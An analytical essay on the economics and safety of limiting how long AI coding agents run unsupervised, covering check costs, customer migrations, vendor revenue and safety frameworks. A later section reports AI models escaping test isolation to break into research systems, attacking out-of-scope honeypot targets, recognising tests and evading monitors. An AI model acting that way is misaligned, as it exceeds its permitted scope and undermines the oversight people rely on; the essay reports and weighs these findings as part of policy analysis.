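An engineer busy supervising five agents can start a sixth in seconds but has no attention left for it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes engineers' time as the expense that software companies long planned around. It is based on a talk by Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for two of the company's agent products. An agent that can run for eight hours without attention can work while its user sleeps or manages other agents.

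### The price of a check

Suppose staff work from nine to five on weekdays. They renew an agent's permission whenever it expires, and once more as they leave. Under a cap of *T* hours, the agent can work for the eight staffed hours and for up to *T* of the sixteen hours before anyone returns:

$$H_{\text{weekday}} = 8 + \min(T, 16)$$

From five on Friday to nine on Monday is 64 hours, so the most an agent can work in a full week is

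$$H_{\text{week}} = 40 + 4\min(T, 16) + \min(T, 64)$$

Each check also costs money. Ten minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs about $17, which the buyer can spread over the hours the agent works before the next check.

| Cap | Most work per weekday | Most work per week | Cost of checks per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 45 hours | $16.67 |
| 7 hours | 15 hours | 75 hours | $2.38 |
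| 8 hours | 16 hours | 80 hours | $2.08 |
| 16 hours | 24 hours | 120 hours | $1.04 |
| 64 hours | 24 hours | 168 hours | $0.26 |

Most of the saving on checks comes from raising the cap from one hour to eight, which saves nearly $15 per agent-hour. Raising it from eight hours to 64 saves less than $2 more. Beyond eight hours, the main benefit to the buyer is that agents can work through nights and weekends. Anthropic's agents cost about $31 an hour to run while building a music program. Hourly checks would have added more than half to that cost, and checks every eight hours about 7%.

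The same arithmetic limits how many agents one person can look after. Someone who did nothing but ten-minute checks could handle six agents under a one-hour cap and 48 under an eight-hour one. In *250,000 Lines of Code/Week*, Bronsdon (2026) interviews Anush Elangovan, an AMD vice president who runs 10 to 12 agents at once. If each of twelve agents needed a ten-minute check every two hours, checking them would take up Elangovan's whole day.

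A large company could pay someone to renew permissions overnight. If that person checked six agents each hour, the cost would be $17 per agent-hour, the same as during the day. A customer with a single agent would pay $100 an hour. A short cap would therefore be hardest on small customers, who can't spread the cost of a night shift over many agents.

All these figures assume that a check takes ten minutes however much the agent has done, which is realistic only if the person skims a log and clicks "continue". Suppose a careful reviewer needs four minutes to get oriented and another six for each hour of agent work. An hourly check still takes ten minutes, but a check after eight hours takes 52, so switching from hourly to eight-hour checks cuts the cost per agent-hour only from about $17 to about $11. A cap therefore adds less to the cost for buyers who would review the work carefully anyway.

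### How often a buyer would choose to check

Checks can also save money, because an agent that has gone off course keeps running up a bill until somebody notices. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the cost of running the agent for an hour, and *r* the chance per hour that it goes so far wrong that its later work is useless. On average, the error comes halfway between two checks, so it wastes about *T*/2 hours. The cost per hour of checking and waste together is roughly

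$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{r\,p\,T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r\,p}}$$

With a $17 check, a $31 agent-hour and a 2% hourly risk, the cheapest interval between checks is about seven hours. If automatic tests reduce the risk to 0.2%, the interval rises to about 23 hours. Better models and tests therefore increase demand for long unattended runs, even among buyers who don't mind supervising.

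When agents cost more, they should be checked more often. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, or about $960 an hour. At that rate, an hour of wasted work costs as much as 57 ten-minute checks. If one check covers all of a researcher's agents, the cheapest interval between checks at a 2% risk is about 80 minutes.

A check at three in the morning costs more than ten minutes' pay. If an engineer would give up $100 to stay in bed, the best interval between checks for the $31 agent rises to about 18 hours, which is longer than the night. The formula counts only wasted computation, but an agent that can delete records or email customers can do far more expensive damage. Its owner then has good reason to check sooner, though less so if somebody else would bear the loss.

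### What customers got for their money

Asana's rewrite of its old tests is the best-documented case, although both accounts of it come from interested parties. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) discloses a partnership with OpenAI, whose Codex agents did the work. Asana paid about $11,000 to use the model and $1,000 for infrastructure. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) compares that $12,000 with roughly $6 million for the previous staffing plan.

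The larger figure is shaky. Gergely of *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, asked Asana how it had made the estimate. Its staff had guessed generously at the time needed to convert one file by hand, multiplied that by the remaining files, about 3,000, added some cleanup work and applied an engineer's hourly rate. The method doesn't account for people getting faster with practice. The five years were how long the job was projected to take as low-priority work done in engineers' spare moments, not five years of anyone's full-time work.

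A comparison with Airbnb suggests a much smaller saving. Gergely reports that Airbnb estimated a similar conversion of 3,500 files would take 1.5 engineer-years by hand. At that rate, Asana's remaining files would have taken about 1.3 engineer-years, or roughly $390,000 at Gergely's figure of $300,000 a year per engineer. Asana's estimate also covered better tests and the removal of older code, but the extra work probably doesn't explain a fifteenfold difference.

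Even so, the project cost only about $21,000 in total, or about 5% of $390,000. That includes about $9,000 for a week and a half of engineering time at the same salary. Human attention made up more than 40% of the $21,000, although the agents worked through the night and people checked on them only each morning and evening. Asana says its staff intervened most often because its own tools were slow and unreliable.

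The agents did run unattended for long stretches. Asana kept the machine from going to sleep, and an evening check followed by a morning one implies gaps of twelve hours or more. But the project didn't depend on those gaps. If the agents worked all 336 hours of the two calendar weeks, the same work would have taken seven and a half weeks with unattended runs capped at one hour, and just over four weeks with an eight-hour cap. A manager would notice the delay, but either schedule is far better than waiting until 2031.

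Stripe's one-day migration supports a similar conclusion, but the evidence is weaker because Anthropic, which sells the model, doesn't describe the supervision. If the agent ran for 24 hours, a one-hour cap would have added about four hours of human checks, costing $400, and a run that began at nine on Monday would have finished at three on Wednesday afternoon. If the alternative was really two months of a team's work, Stripe would still have saved nearly all of it.

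Shorter jobs give people even less need to leave the agent unsupervised. Base44, which makes an app-building tool, asked Claude Fable 5 to rebuild the instructions behind its product. According to Anthropic, the agent spent about an hour going over questions with the team, then worked alone for four hours and produced 90% to 95% of what the team needed. A one-hour cap on unsupervised work would have added three checks, or about $50 of somebody's time. The team tested and released the changes the same afternoon, so people were evidently available to make those checks.

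Gergely writes that engineers also had to plan other large migrations, design ways to verify the work and stay involved throughout. At Uber, two engineers used AI to convert 600,000 tests in four months. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to a new programming language in two weeks at an API cost of $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, so his project also demonstrates the company's products.

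AMD's figures cover a whole organization but don't show how long any agent worked alone. The *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* mentions that agents resolve reported issues and that AI writes more than 80% of the production code in some components. AMD also reports a 30% gain in productivity. In *From AI Copilots to Agent Swarms*, AMD's Zdravkovic (2026) recalls that the company had hoped for 25% over two or three years. A 30% gain means the same output from about 23% less labor, so most of the human work remained even with widespread use of agents.

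AMD also benefits from enthusiasm about agents. Its *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* (2026) says that Anthropic plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD chips, and that agents need roughly four times as much work from ordinary processors as a traditional AI query. AMD sells those processors too. Its *What are Agent Computers?* promotes AMD machines to small businesses by describing agents that "work the night shift so you don't have to".

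### What sellers earn from longer runs

According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Anthropic gets roughly 80% of its revenue from business customers and has been moving from fixed subscriptions toward charging for use. At launch, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Because the harness resends the agent's history at every step, customers pay for input as well as output throughout a long run.

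In the calculation above, lifting a one-hour cap raises the most an agent can work in a week from 45 hours to 168. At $31 an hour, the customer's weekly bill could rise from about $1,400 to $5,200. The seller's actual gain is smaller, because few customers have enough work to fill every hour and a customer under a cap could start four agents instead of one. But the gain comes at times when the customer's staff are asleep and can't start more agents.

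Vendors charge for tokens, not hours, so a run that spends half the night waiting for tests isn't especially profitable. Buyers also prefer a model that finishes sooner, and Anthropic advertised Fable 5 as using fewer tokens than its predecessors. A vendor can still earn more if cheaper work leads customers to delegate more. In September, Anthropic cut its price for rereading already processed text by 75%, which should make long-running agents cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

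The price cut matters because long runs involve so much rereading. In the earlier example of a program moved to a new language, the model read about 110 million tokens, nearly all of which it had already read. At Anthropic's November price of 20 cents per million, that costs $22. At four times that price, it would cost $88. A seller that wanted to discourage long runs would be unlikely to reduce this charge.

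Flat-rate subscriptions give the seller the opposite incentive, because each extra hour adds to its costs and brings in no extra revenue. This is one reason subscriptions have usage limits. Willison (2026) describes a project by Puter that used an estimated $25,000 worth of Claude tokens but cost far less because Puter had a subscription. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks and charge for it by use, at least until it had more computing capacity. It kept postponing the change, then made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans in July. Willison attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

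Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when revenue reached just under $17 billion by the count in Sacra's *Anthropic*. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August, but Fortune (2026) cautions that the two companies may not calculate annualized revenue in the same way.

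These totals don't show how much customers value long runs. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of its public launch. But the median turn in that product lasted under a minute. Many short turns can bring in as much money as a few long ones, and neither company publishes revenue by run length.

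Anthropic's spending plans are a clearer sign of its incentives. Its stock-market filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending.

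A company short of computing power loses little by capping its agents' hours, because other customers will buy the capacity. In June, when Anthropic was rationing access to Fable 5, a cap might have helped it serve more people. Once Anthropic has committed to pay for far more capacity, it loses money on each hour it can't sell, and overnight agent runs are among the few sources of demand for a data center while most people in its time zone are asleep. These commitments give Anthropic a stronger reason to oppose a cap in the future than it had in the summer of 2026.

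### Why many buyers hold back

Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for the longest work, but customers spent more on the older Opus 4.8. Willison cites data from Ramp, which issues credit cards to businesses, on spending by about 70,000 firms. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Opus 4.8 for 28%. Fable costs more per token, so its share of the actual work was probably even smaller. Willison also quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who found Fable incredible but very expensive, and cheaper models "good enough" for most code.

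Price per token can mislead, however. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, relays users' complaints that Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 and takes a long time to run. It also cites Anthropic's early test results, in which Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting roughly matched Opus 5.5's best score at about half the cost per task. For buyers who want finished work, the cost per completed task, including failed attempts, is a better measure. But many companies notice the monthly bill first, and Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organizations have already pulled back because of it.

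Reviewing the output is another expense, and an overnight run can increase it. If four agents each leave 2,000 changed lines by morning, an engineer who reads 500 lines an hour needs two working days to review them. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) identifies review as the next bottleneck. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey in which the bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, which commissioned that survey, sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, so it had an interest in the result.

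*Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that companies still use manual checks to decide what goes into live software. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports the admission in its title and cites a finding that verification "has not kept pace". Both can be true if people approve changes they haven't fully read.

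*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence of caution, covering many kinds of agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of the survey respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. Only one let an agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks.

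The teams limited their agents because they couldn't rely on them to be consistently right, and because most of the work had no equivalent of a test suite. When an agent prepares an insurance claim, for example, a mistake may not show up until the insurer refuses to pay. Model prices don't explain the limits, since several teams told Pan and colleagues that even the most powerful models cost a negligible amount compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time they saved. A ten-step agent almost certainly finishes within an hour, so a one-hour cap would not have affected most of these businesses.

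The study is somewhat dated because Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, before the release of the models that customers credit with dependable overnight work. The sample also leaned toward the researchers' professional networks, and only 60 respondents answered the question about steps. Some of the limits they reported have surely loosened. But the interviewed teams had deliberately built human review into their systems, and Pan and colleagues suggest that this review may last even as the models improve.

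### Finished work and absent supervisors

The businesses that supervised their agents still wanted them to work in the background. Fifteen of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews could run their agents without anyone waiting for the answer, and some processed requests in overnight batches. In one case, agents prepared the paperwork for insurance approvals, which saved clinicians time because they no longer had to do it or wait for it. They would have saved that time even if an expert had read every form before it went out.

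Most of the customer cases fit this pattern. Asana wanted its tests rewritten, Stripe wanted its code changed, and both could have tolerated a supervisor who looked in every few hours. Because vendors sell the finished work and the long unsupervised run as one product, a purchase doesn't show which one the customer would pay extra for. A vendor could find out by selling two versions of the same agent at different prices, one that requires a check every four hours and one that doesn't. The price difference that customers accepted would directly measure what they will pay to avoid supervising.

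Some work loses its value if a person has to be present. An agent that investigates server failures at night is useful because the engineers are asleep. Cognition's Devin can already watch a company's chat channel or live systems and look into a problem without being asked. Its research chief, Silas Alberti, told Anthropic that 90% of agent sessions would begin this way within a year or two. Alberti has a commercial interest in that forecast because Cognition sells such agents.

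The most extreme buyer is Spawn, an online game whose players change the game world by typing requests. Jacob Sansbury, who is building it, describes a swarm of agents that edit the live program and release new versions every hour. Willison reports that the tokens cost over $3 million a month, 30 times the payroll. That would employ 120 engineers at $300,000 a year, so Spawn is spending far more on agents than it could be saving in wages. It is paying for speed, since a player who reports a bug usually gets the fix within an hour.

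Spawn treats an hour without a new release as an emergency, so it can't wait for a person to read each change. Yet its individual jobs are short. Sansbury writes that agents can keep track of only a few hours of work, and that frequent releases help them stay coherent. A one-hour cap on each run might hardly affect Spawn, but a rule that a person must approve every release would make its way of working impossible. At Asana, a person already reviewed every change but the agents ran all night, so a duration cap would slow the company down even though it supervised its agents more closely than Spawn does.

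Spawn can work this way because its product is a game and it can undo a broken change in 30 seconds, so a player who finds a castle missing doesn't wait long. When Sansbury's team asked a different model to fix security problems, it turned off the insecure features, and everything stopped working. Willison thinks the approach works surprisingly well for a game but has trouble imagining it for software where mistakes matter more. In payment software, undoing a change within 30 seconds may still be too late to recover money sent to the wrong account.

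## Limits on run length that products already carry

Many agent products already limit how long an agent can work. A few limits are in minutes, but most are usage quotas, which a customer can use up in one long run or many short ones.

The cloud version of Codex that OpenAI released in May 2025 worked alone for up to 30 minutes, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview with two Codex developers. That September, Replit, whose agent builds apps from typed descriptions, advertised runs of up to 200 minutes for its Agent 3, and OpenAI reported runs of more than seven hours in testing. Vendors used the 30- and 200-minute limits as selling points to show buyers how much the agents could do alone, and they raised such figures as soon as they could. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, a company that would give Codex a suitable environment for long-running tasks, according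 to Hale's *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex* (2026).

### Quotas that money can extend

Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits on its Claude subscriptions in August 2025, after some subscribers had run Claude Code around the clock. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. On the $200 plan, most could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Claude Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of the more expensive Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so one agent using Sonnet could run nonstop without reaching the limit, but one using Opus would run out within two days. Subscribers on this plan who ran out could buy more usage at the prices Anthropic charges developers.

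A weekly quota is a poor substitute for a duration cap. Suppose two subscribers each have 40 hours a week. One does eighty half-hour runs and reads the result of each, while the other starts a single 40-hour run and comes back when it stops. Both use the same amount of quota, but an eight-hour cap would make the second subscriber return four times before the end. Subscribers can also buy more hours without looking at anything the agent has done.

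OpenAI included its model GPT-6 Astra in existing subscription allowances and also sells credits to customers who want more use. When it added a cheaper model in October, it left each plan's overall limits unchanged, according to *Note sulla versione* (2026), the Italian edition of its release notes. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* warns users that a long-running thread may cost more than a fresh short one.

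Computing costs also determined who could have a dot. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that individuals at first needed a $100-a-month plan, and that OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan only after it had begun sending some tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI says one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, handles harder everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra.

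OpenAI also said that its early users had helped make Dots more reliable, and Ortiz attributes the later European launch to the time needed for regulatory approval. None of these reasons, including cost, concerned how long a dot should work before its owner looks at it.

Limits based on cost also loosen as tasks get cheaper, even if no one has decided that longer runs are safe. An allowance that covered ten of those everyday tasks with GPT-6 Astra would cover about seventy with GPT-6.2 Sol. If a customer's only regular check came when the allowance ran out, the agent would do about seven times as much work between checks.

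### Persistent mode

On August 27, 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex. Its reporters had found the setting in the public code of the command-line version, where new features usually appear before reaching OpenAI's other agents. *AI开始自己“找活干”* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays that Codex's existing modes stop after minutes or hours, even if the task is unfinished. The new setting's description reads "Continue working until put to sleep".

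Some users complained that Codex shut itself off before finishing, according to *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* (Dellinger, 2026). Microsoft had already announced an always-on agent, and Dellinger thought OpenAI was starting to fall behind.

A persistent agent would spend much of its time waiting between checks. Suppose an engineer asks Codex to fix an order page that shows dates the wrong way round. Codex makes the change and submits it to the company's server, where the tests take forty minutes. In Persistent mode, it would record its goal, the current status, what counts as finished and the time of its next check. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a commentary on the public code, describes an agent that wakes every one to three minutes while work is active and less often when progress is slow. If a test fails, the agent investigates. If they all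 pass, it can tell the engineer and look for something else to do. With the /goal command, a person sets the finishing condition, but in Persistent mode the model would choose both when to wake and what to work on.

OpenAI was preparing to remove the time limit, but its instructions still restrict those choices. According to the text quoted in *OpenAI desarrolla una IA que trabaja sola durante días enteros* (Miranda, 2026), the agent should finish a known outstanding task or check that a change has taken effect, and not invent unrelated work. It may use what it knows about the user to rank possible follow-ups, but not to infer new permissions. The instructions state, "Persistence does not broaden that scope," and still require the agent to get approval before changing anything outside the user's own system.

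The setting appeared next to "low", "medium" and "max" in the menu where users choose how much reasoning to pay for. This placement suggests that OpenAI thought of run length mainly as a matter of computing power. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI hopes more proactive agents will increase use of its most advanced models, which only a small share of ChatGPT users currently use.

Customers could still stop many persistent runs because of cost. The instructions forbid the agent to end a monitoring job early, so a request to watch a website has no set end. Checking every three minutes for a week would mean 3,360 checks. If the agent reread 50,000 tokens each time, it would process 168 million tokens and cost $1,680 at GPT-6 Astra's standard input price. The real bill would probably be lower, because OpenAI charges separately for text it has already processed and the agent would check less often when little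 was happening. But the bill would still give the customer more reason to stop the agent than the fact that nobody had inspected its work.

OpenAI told Wired that it was testing the mode but had no immediate plans to launch it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its core products, described the public code as something like a shared playground. On September 3, *Fix the Code* reported that the setting was still disabled on OpenAI's servers. The commentary attributes this to unsettled billing and, more fundamentally, the models' poor judgment about when to act. It cites a test in which the best model correctly judged whether to offer help 64.4% of the time. That is a plausible reason for caution, but it is the commentator's inference, not OpenAI's explanation.

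The mode was probably still unreleased in mid-November. It isn't listed in OpenAI's release notes for late October or in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) for October 27 to November 18, though those notes wouldn't show a launch in September or early October. OpenAI had already released much of the same behavior on September 29 in its Dots agents. A dot can keep working after its owner closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), and it looks for tasks without being asked.

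Codex also made it a little easier to continue interrupted work that autumn. From October 31, users who reopened the desktop app after a crash could choose whether to resume interrupted chats or keep them paused. Ten days later, the app began automatically resuming interrupted chats that had been active in the past 24 hours. Having to choose had given users a chance to reconsider the job, though probably few used it for that.

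### What an agent may touch

Codex has other limits that are plainly meant for safety. By default, the agent has no network access. On a user's computer, the operating system also enforces a sandbox, which typically confines the agent to the project's folder, and an approval policy determines which actions need permission. These restrictions depend on what the agent tries to do and don't change with the length of the run.

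Sandbox restrictions are stronger than the rules in Persistent mode's instructions, because a model can ignore an instruction but can only get out of a sandbox through a flaw in the software. Codex's November 18 release fixed one such flaw, which let threads started by another thread lose their sandbox restrictions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests escaped their isolation and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It also strengthened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring and gave its models more training in respecting restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but none of these measures set a maximum run length.

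凤凰网 reports that the research model mainly responsible had been trained for high persistence. OpenAI took that model offline, but said it had also trained upcoming models, including Astra, to support persistent agents. It evidently aimed to keep the persistence and make the agents better at staying within bounds, though a cap on run length would have been a natural measure to consider.

OpenAI built a test to see whether that had worked. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks, and added "honeypots", decoy targets that the model has no permission to attack. A model stuck on a difficult or impossible task could give up, keep trying or attack the surrounding systems to get a result. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. *Path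 to Astra*, published shortly before the launch, gives 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol in tests where it was told to develop exploits, so the older model's rate seems to depend on the setup, though the improvement is large on either figure.

How much a score of 0% rules out depends on the number of trials. If the true rate of violations is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives an approximate upper limit:

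$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred clean trials would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%.

Other results suggest that the rate outside this test isn't zero. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra would still pursue some out-of-scope actions. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* adds that the model often recognizes when it is being tested and is good at evading monitors, which makes high scores harder to trust.

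The longer an agent runs, the more even a very low rate of violations matters. On computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehavior, Astra had a bad outcome 1.8% of the time with automatic review turned on. If the rate in ordinary work were a hundredth of that, an agent that completed 1,000 tasks would still have a 16% chance of at least one bad outcome.

### What it takes to lift a limit

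Limits on time and use differ from limits on scope in who, or what, can lift them.

| Limit | What triggers it | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's weekly limits, from August 2025 | Total use | Payment on the larger plans, or waiting for the next week |
| Allowances for GPT-6 Astra | Total use | Payment |
| Early access to Dots | The price of the user's plan | Payment, then cheaper models |
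| Codex's approval policy | An action that needs permission | A person's approval |
| The approval rule in Persistent mode | A change outside the user's system | A person's approval |
| Astra's misalignment monitor | Suspected unauthorized behavior | A person's review, in ChatGPT and Codex |

GPT-6 Astra is a rough test of whether vendors use time limits for safety, because it is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI responded by controlling what the agent does rather than how long it runs. It made the launch version refuse advanced hacking tasks and added monitoring wherever the model uses tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". It left subscription allowances as they were and sold credits for additional use.

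In Codex, Astra can also keep working after it asks a question, as long as the work doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions on minor points and waits only for consequential decisions. An engineer who goes home without answering may find most of the job done the next morning, whereas an earlier agent might have stopped at the first question.

OpenAI's misalignment monitor is the closest thing to a safety limit on run time. OpenAI warns that it may mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops. The monitor can bring a person back to a long run, but only when it flags something suspicious, and OpenAI says it will keep adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

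## Whether a voluntary duration cap could last

Today's products limit what an agent costs and what it may access, but a developer could also publicly promise to limit how long its agents run. The obvious place for such a promise is the company's *frontier safety framework*, which describes how it will handle catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contain no limit on run length. The table gives the closest provision in each.

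| Developer and version | Closest provision | Effect on a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk reports must cover any internal model doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Disclosure only |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Example safeguards include forced human approval of actions and limits on "persistence or state" | Could stop an agent at particular actions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Example safeguards include "limiting affordances", meaning what a model is able to do | Could narrow the agent's options |
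| Meta, April 2026 | Further tests for a model that consistently completes two-hour software tasks | None |

Of OpenAI's examples, "persistence" sounds most like a time limit, but OpenAI doesn't define the word, and it could refer to data an agent keeps between sessions. OpenAI also says its examples aren't a checklist of what it will do. The same framework names "long-range autonomy" as a subject for research. OpenAI defines this as the ability to perform a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and says it will decide on safeguards as its understanding improves. The framework was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to Astra.

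Meta's two-hour threshold refers to the length of a task. A model that passes it faces harder tests, such as whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer, but Meta doesn't then restrict how long customers may run it.

These documents are about disasters, so it isn't surprising that they don't mention run length. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond a corrupted billing system or an emptied inbox. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and starts with their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A developer could also have an unpublished rule on run length.

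### Why capping alone loses money

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell equally good agents, and each earns $100 million a year from them when neither has a cap. (All figures here are invented.) If only A introduces a one-hour cap, its customers give their agents less work, which costs A $10 million. Some customers also switch, which moves another $20 million from A to B. If both developers introduce the cap, each loses only $10 million, because customers can't avoid the cap by switching.

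Long runs also cause accidents, and a well-publicized accident makes buyers wary of everyone's agents. Suppose that each developer without a cap causes accidents that cost both companies $15 million a year. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | B caps | B doesn't cap |
|---|---|---|
| A caps | A 90, B 90 | A 55, B 105 |
| A doesn't cap | A 105, B 55 | A 70, B 70 |

Both companies prefer the top left outcome, where each earns $90 million, to the bottom right, where each earns $70 million. But each company earns $15 million more without a cap, whatever the other does, so if both follow their own interest, they end up in the bottom right. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

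The trouble is that A pays for its whole cap but gets only half the benefit. The cap prevents $30 million in accident costs, half of which B would have borne. In general, a developer does better to keep a cap only if

$$a + s > g$$

where *g* is the profit it would regain by dropping the cap, *a* is its own share of the accident costs that the cap prevents, and *s* is anything else that rewards the cap, such as cheaper insurance. In the example, *g* is 30, *a* is 15 and *s* is zero.

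One developer could keep a cap without the other if those numbers changed. If A's agents were so good that no customer would switch, *g* would fall to 10 and A would keep its cap whatever B did. So a developer with a clear lead can keep a cap that an equal competitor can't. If accidents cost each uncapped developer less than $5 million, there would be no dilemma, because the two companies would earn more without caps than with a binding agreement to keep them. Customers and bystanders might still want a cap, since the table leaves out the harm they suffer.

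### What happened to costlier promises

Developers have already rewritten safety commitments with their competitors in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

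That last condition would prevent a race all the way to the bottom, but if OpenAI applied the same rule to a duration cap, it could still loosen the cap a lot. If its cap were eight hours and a competitor had none, OpenAI could raise the cap to 72 hours, enough for an agent to run from Friday evening to Monday morning, and still be more protective than the competitor. The clause only permits OpenAI to lower safeguards, and isn't evidence that it has ever done so.

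Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a safety pledge from its policy. As Semafor describes it, the pledge required Anthropic to stop training a model that had reached certain capabilities unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. Anthropic writes in the policy that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet, which means it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose.

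The company openly gave competition as a reason. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that a statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that many now expect it to make some effort on safety, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans".

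*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic didn't lower any of the protections it already had. These include filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, which Anthropic promises in the policy to maintain or improve regardless of what other companies do. So Anthropic kept safeguards that it could run while still selling its products, and dropped a promise that might have stopped it from training its next model. Commercially, a duration cap is much closer to the safeguards, because a company with an eight-hour cap would lose some night and weekend work but could keep selling everything else.

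In April 2026, Meta also softened its framework. It changed the instruction for models at its "critical" risk level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the "high" level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But it also widened both levels to include models that could "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe, not just those that would "uniquely enable" one, so more models should trigger the rules. Meta doesn't cite competition as a reason in its change log.

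These documents are also easy to revise. Anthropic changed its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. Most of the changes were minor, and the company's board must approve each new version. A cap that existed only as a product setting wouldn't need board approval to change.

The argument that unilateral safeguards are futile is stronger for weapons than for run length. Google DeepMind writes that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model, so strict rules at three companies achieve little if a fourth has none. By contrast, when an unattended agent corrupts billing records, most of the harm falls on the customer who left it running. If a cap drives away 40 of every 100 customers who want overnight runs,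 the other 60 are still safer. A developer could therefore say that competition had made its cap too expensive, but not that the cap no longer protected anyone.

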